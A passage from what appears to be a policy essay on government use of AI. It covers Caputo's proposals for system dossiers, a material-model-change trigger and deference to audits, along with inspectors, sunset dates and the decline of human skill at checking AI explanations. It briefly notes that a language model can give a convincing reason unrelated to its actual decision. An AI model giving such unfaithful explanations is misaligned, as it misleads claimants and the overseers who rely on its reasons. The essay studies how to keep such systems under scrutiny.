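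Caputo suggests similar help with proposed rules. An agency would publish a plain explanation linked to its evidence, along with a chatbot that people could ask how the rule would affect them. A second tool would help them turn a complaint into a comment that the agency has to answer. It could also flag objections that had nothing to do with the rule. Such a warning might have kept thousands of people from asking five bank regulators for a law that only Congress could pass.

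Downs's arithmetic suggests that AI could greatly improve people's understanding of decisions about themselves while leaving most of them almost as ignorant of the rules that everyone lives under. In the earlier example, a voter stood to gain a tenth of a cent from studying a banking law for ten hours, $200 worth of time. If AI cut the ten hours to six minutes, the time would be worth $2, still 2,000 times the expected gain. But for a person who receives a demand for $4,000, an hour with a good explanation could save the whole amount. AI would improve understanding of general rules mainly among people who study them out of duty or interest, like the members of Occupy the SEC, who could get through a proposal faster.

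Banks and campaigners can use the same tools. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) expects AI to make citizens' ballot initiatives cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft laws, find likely supporters and tailor messages to them. Voters might then face more ballot questions, with less public discussion of each. Caputo concedes that well-funded groups will have better AI, but argues that they have less to gain from it than ordinary citizens because they already dominate public comment.

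It is also unclear how well AI represents public roles. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) searched three small language models for internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty and civic role, meaning the duties of a position like judge or teacher. In one model, honesty scored 0.707 and civic role −0.047. The paper concludes that AI lacks a sense of institutional responsibility. But the models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and the study measured internal patterns rather than the quality of explanations. A more useful test would give people an AI explanation of a real decision and ask them who made the decision and how to appeal it.

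### Testing, inspecting and naming

An agency could run a test like this before it adopts a system. It would show several hundred people a realistic decision and ask what they should do next, why the result came out as it did, and who could change it. These questions would test practical understanding, understanding of mechanism and understanding of responsibility, respectively. The FTC's mortgage experiment is an encouraging precedent because it showed that a better form helped and which parts people still missed.

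But a clear letter can still be wrong. The Robodebt debts would have been unlawful even if the letters had been perfectly clear. Someone also has to check the decisions, and the agency is a poor choice. Darius and colleagues note that officials under pressure to be efficient tend to treat criticism as a challenge to their authority and defend a system even as evidence of harm builds up. The researchers think outside groups can correct faults that internal checks miss.

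The factory inspectors of 1833 are the best historical model for such a check, because they had the power to look for themselves. An AI inspector would need to run test cases through a system, read its records and question the company that built it. If each of the 445 high-impact uses that American agencies listed for 2025 took two people three months to inspect, about 220 inspectors could check them all once a year. That is a modest number for a national government, and they would cover their field much better than the first factory inspectors could. Caputo adds that correcting an AI system changes every case it handles, unlike correcting one biased caseworker, which leaves thousands of others unchanged.

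Inspectors do little for people who cannot reach them. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, warns that a society can keep a few experts and still leave most people without a usable way to get reasons or a remedy. Inspectors can also fail, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did when officials misled the office about Robodebt. Funding for inspectors should therefore also support legal aid and advice centers, and it needs to come from a budget the inspected agency cannot cut. Even so, a government that dislikes the findings can appoint friendlier inspectors.

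Naming a responsible official is much cheaper, and the notices in British mills and the American mortgage forms are precedents for it. The named official may be a scapegoat, like the French mayors blamed for bad loans they had inherited, and so should have the power to suspend the system and reopen cases. Naming someone too senior does not help much either. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, voters can blame the president for almost anything an agency does, but a person whose benefits have stopped needs an official who will read their file.

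### Adoption that can be undone

An agency can also follow Collingridge's advice and adopt AI in stages, starting with one office or one type of case and expanding only if the results are good. The Dutch government could drop SyRI easily partly because the system was small. Russia did not try out its voucher program this way, and once the shares had new owners, nobody could easily take them back.

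Governments often keep what they introduced as an experiment or an emergency measure. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) gives the examples of contact-tracing apps, predictive policing and automated benefit denials that outlast the crisis and become routine. One defense is to set an end date, so that a system stops unless the legislature votes to keep it. Britain's wartime income tax ended this way in 1816, when petitioners persuaded MPs not to renew it. (It came back in 1842 and has stayed ever since.)

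An end date works only if the agency can still do the work without AI. Suppose an agency has 500 caseworkers, automates their decisions and stops hiring. If a fifth of the remaining staff leave every year, about 205 are left after four years, and stopping Robodebt took longer than that. A court could then order the agency to return to human decisions, but the agency would not have enough staff to comply. Staged adoption therefore requires paying some staff to do work that a computer could do more cheaply, which a finance ministry will see as waste.

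Delay also has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology, but they object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself. One of their examples is a ban on AI legal advice, since such advice might help the claimants that caution is supposed to protect. The case for going slowly is strongest where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as ending someone's only income, and weakest where a person can easily ignore the system.

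### A dossier, a trigger and an audit

Caputo wants to use AI to make government easier to check as well as more efficient, and proposes three changes to American administrative law. The first is a "Model and System Dossier", a file that an agency would add to its official record whenever it adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. A system that sorts mail would need very little documentation. For one that recommends denying disability benefits, the file would cover:

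- what the system does, and whether human reviewers ever actually overrule it
- where its data came from, and any known gaps
- how accurate it is, including for different groups of people
- how testers tried to make it fail, and what they found
- how the agency will notice if it gets worse
- what anyone can reconstruct about the reasons for a decision
- every change to the system, with the reason for it
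- who is responsible for it
- what the seller's contract allows the agency and its auditors to see

The second proposal, the material-model-change trigger, covers updates that change how an agency treats people without any change in the law. Suppose a system handles a million disability claims a year, and an update lowers the approval rate from 40% to 36%. Each year 40,000 fewer people would get benefits. Under Caputo's proposal, the agency would set thresholds in advance. If an update crossed one, the agency would have to revise the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects. The trigger could also apply if an update changed which evidence counted most, affected some groups differently or replaced the system's basic design. If the update in effect created a new rule, the agency would have to follow the normal procedure for amending rules. Small repairs would need only an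 entry in the change log.

The third proposal concerns judges, who cannot assess an AI model any better than they could assess a railroad rate. Under "deference to audit", they would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored its system to a set standard and whether an independent party had confirmed this. If so, they would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. Caputo would have units inside each agency do some of the auditing. Outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office would check those units, and a central office would review the most important systems.

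If a court found a serious flaw, it might hesitate to cancel every decision the system had made, because this could leave millions of people waiting for new decisions. Caputo would often let the decisions stand while the agency fixed the problem, but accepts that a court may have to cancel them if the system had systematically refused eligible people.

The trigger is the most original of the three because it addresses sudden, invisible changes that earlier institutions could not make. Its effectiveness depends on where agencies set the thresholds. An agency could avoid attention by making several small updates that each stayed just below the threshold, so the rule would have to count their combined effect.

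In the 2000s, investors trusted credit ratings even though banks paid for them and nobody checked the whole chain. Judges who defer to audits could make the same mistake if agencies chose their own auditors, or if one auditor approved the data and another approved the model while nobody followed a real claim from application to decision letter. Caputo's outside auditors would help more with the first problem than with the second.

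The proposals could also add to the paperwork that Caputo blames for making government hard to follow. He argues that the cost of oversight has to rise more slowly than the complexity of what it oversees, and acknowledges that otherwise the dossier becomes "another sediment layer" and the proposal fails. Suppose a $2 million audit covers a system that decides a million cases a year, which comes to $2 a case. If every monthly update needed a full audit, the cost would be $24 a case. The plan works if auditors can automate most of their tests and reuse them after each update. Agencies could check whether costs are rising too quickly by recording what each audit costs.

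### Who can judge the explanations

Inspectors, judges and claimants would all need to tell a good AI explanation from a bad one. This is hard even for someone paying attention, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Caputo suggests checking whether the cited evidence exists and how the system treats similar cases. If the reason given in a letter is a missing medical report, for instance, an auditor can add the report and run the case again.

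Relying on such explanations may also make people worse at judging them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies to AI the old observation that supervisors get less practice as machines take over more routine work, yet must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. The paper reviews early evidence that sustained use of AI weakens people's analytical skills and their ability to notice abnormalities. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) treats this kind of loss as evidence for the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

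The evidence is still thin. In surveys, people who use AI more do worse on measures of critical thinking, but as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, comparing people at a single moment cannot show that anyone's skills have declined. People who find critical thinking difficult may simply use AI more. The same paper cites experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logic problems, but they overestimated how well they had done. That is a bad sign for oversight, because people who overrate their understanding are unlikely to ask for a second opinion. These studies don't show how well caseworkers or claimants would judge an explanation after years of relying on AI.

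Yao thinks the problem would remain even if AI made no mistakes. A public agency might send an applicant a clear and correct decision, while nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule is the way it is. Yao calls this "capacity dissolution", in which decisions stay good but people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. The loss is easy to miss because everything looks better than before, and each task people hand over removes another chance to practice. Yao offers a philosophical argument rather than a measurement, but describes a loss that an accuracy test would not detect.

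Law professors Hartzog and Silbey go much further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" because AI erodes expertise, cuts decisions short and isolates people. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that people have relied on outside aids since the invention of writing, and that the danger comes from handing over judgment without a plan for preserving their own. An agency with such a plan might have caseworkers decide some cases before they see the computer's answer, or insert known errors into its advice to see who catches them. Caputo would also look for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them.

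People have always depended on explanations they could not check. Few Lancashire weavers could have redone their union secretary's arithmetic, but the employers had their own experts and reason to point out mistakes. AI could weaken this protection if all sides consult the same model. Suppose a caseworker, a claimant's lawyer, an auditor and a judge each miss one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, one error in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they rely on the same AI system and miss the same errors, one in ten does. The CDO specialists of the 2000s underestimated a similar risk when they assumed that mortgage securities were unlikely to fail together.

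Using different AI systems would help, but competing companies may train their models on much of the same text. A check is more reliable when it uses information the AI did not supply. Robodebt's victims could compare the figures with their own memories. But when an AI system explains why the government chose one benefit formula over another, a claimant has no such memory to check it against. The claimant would need to hear from someone who knows the subject and has a reason to disagree.
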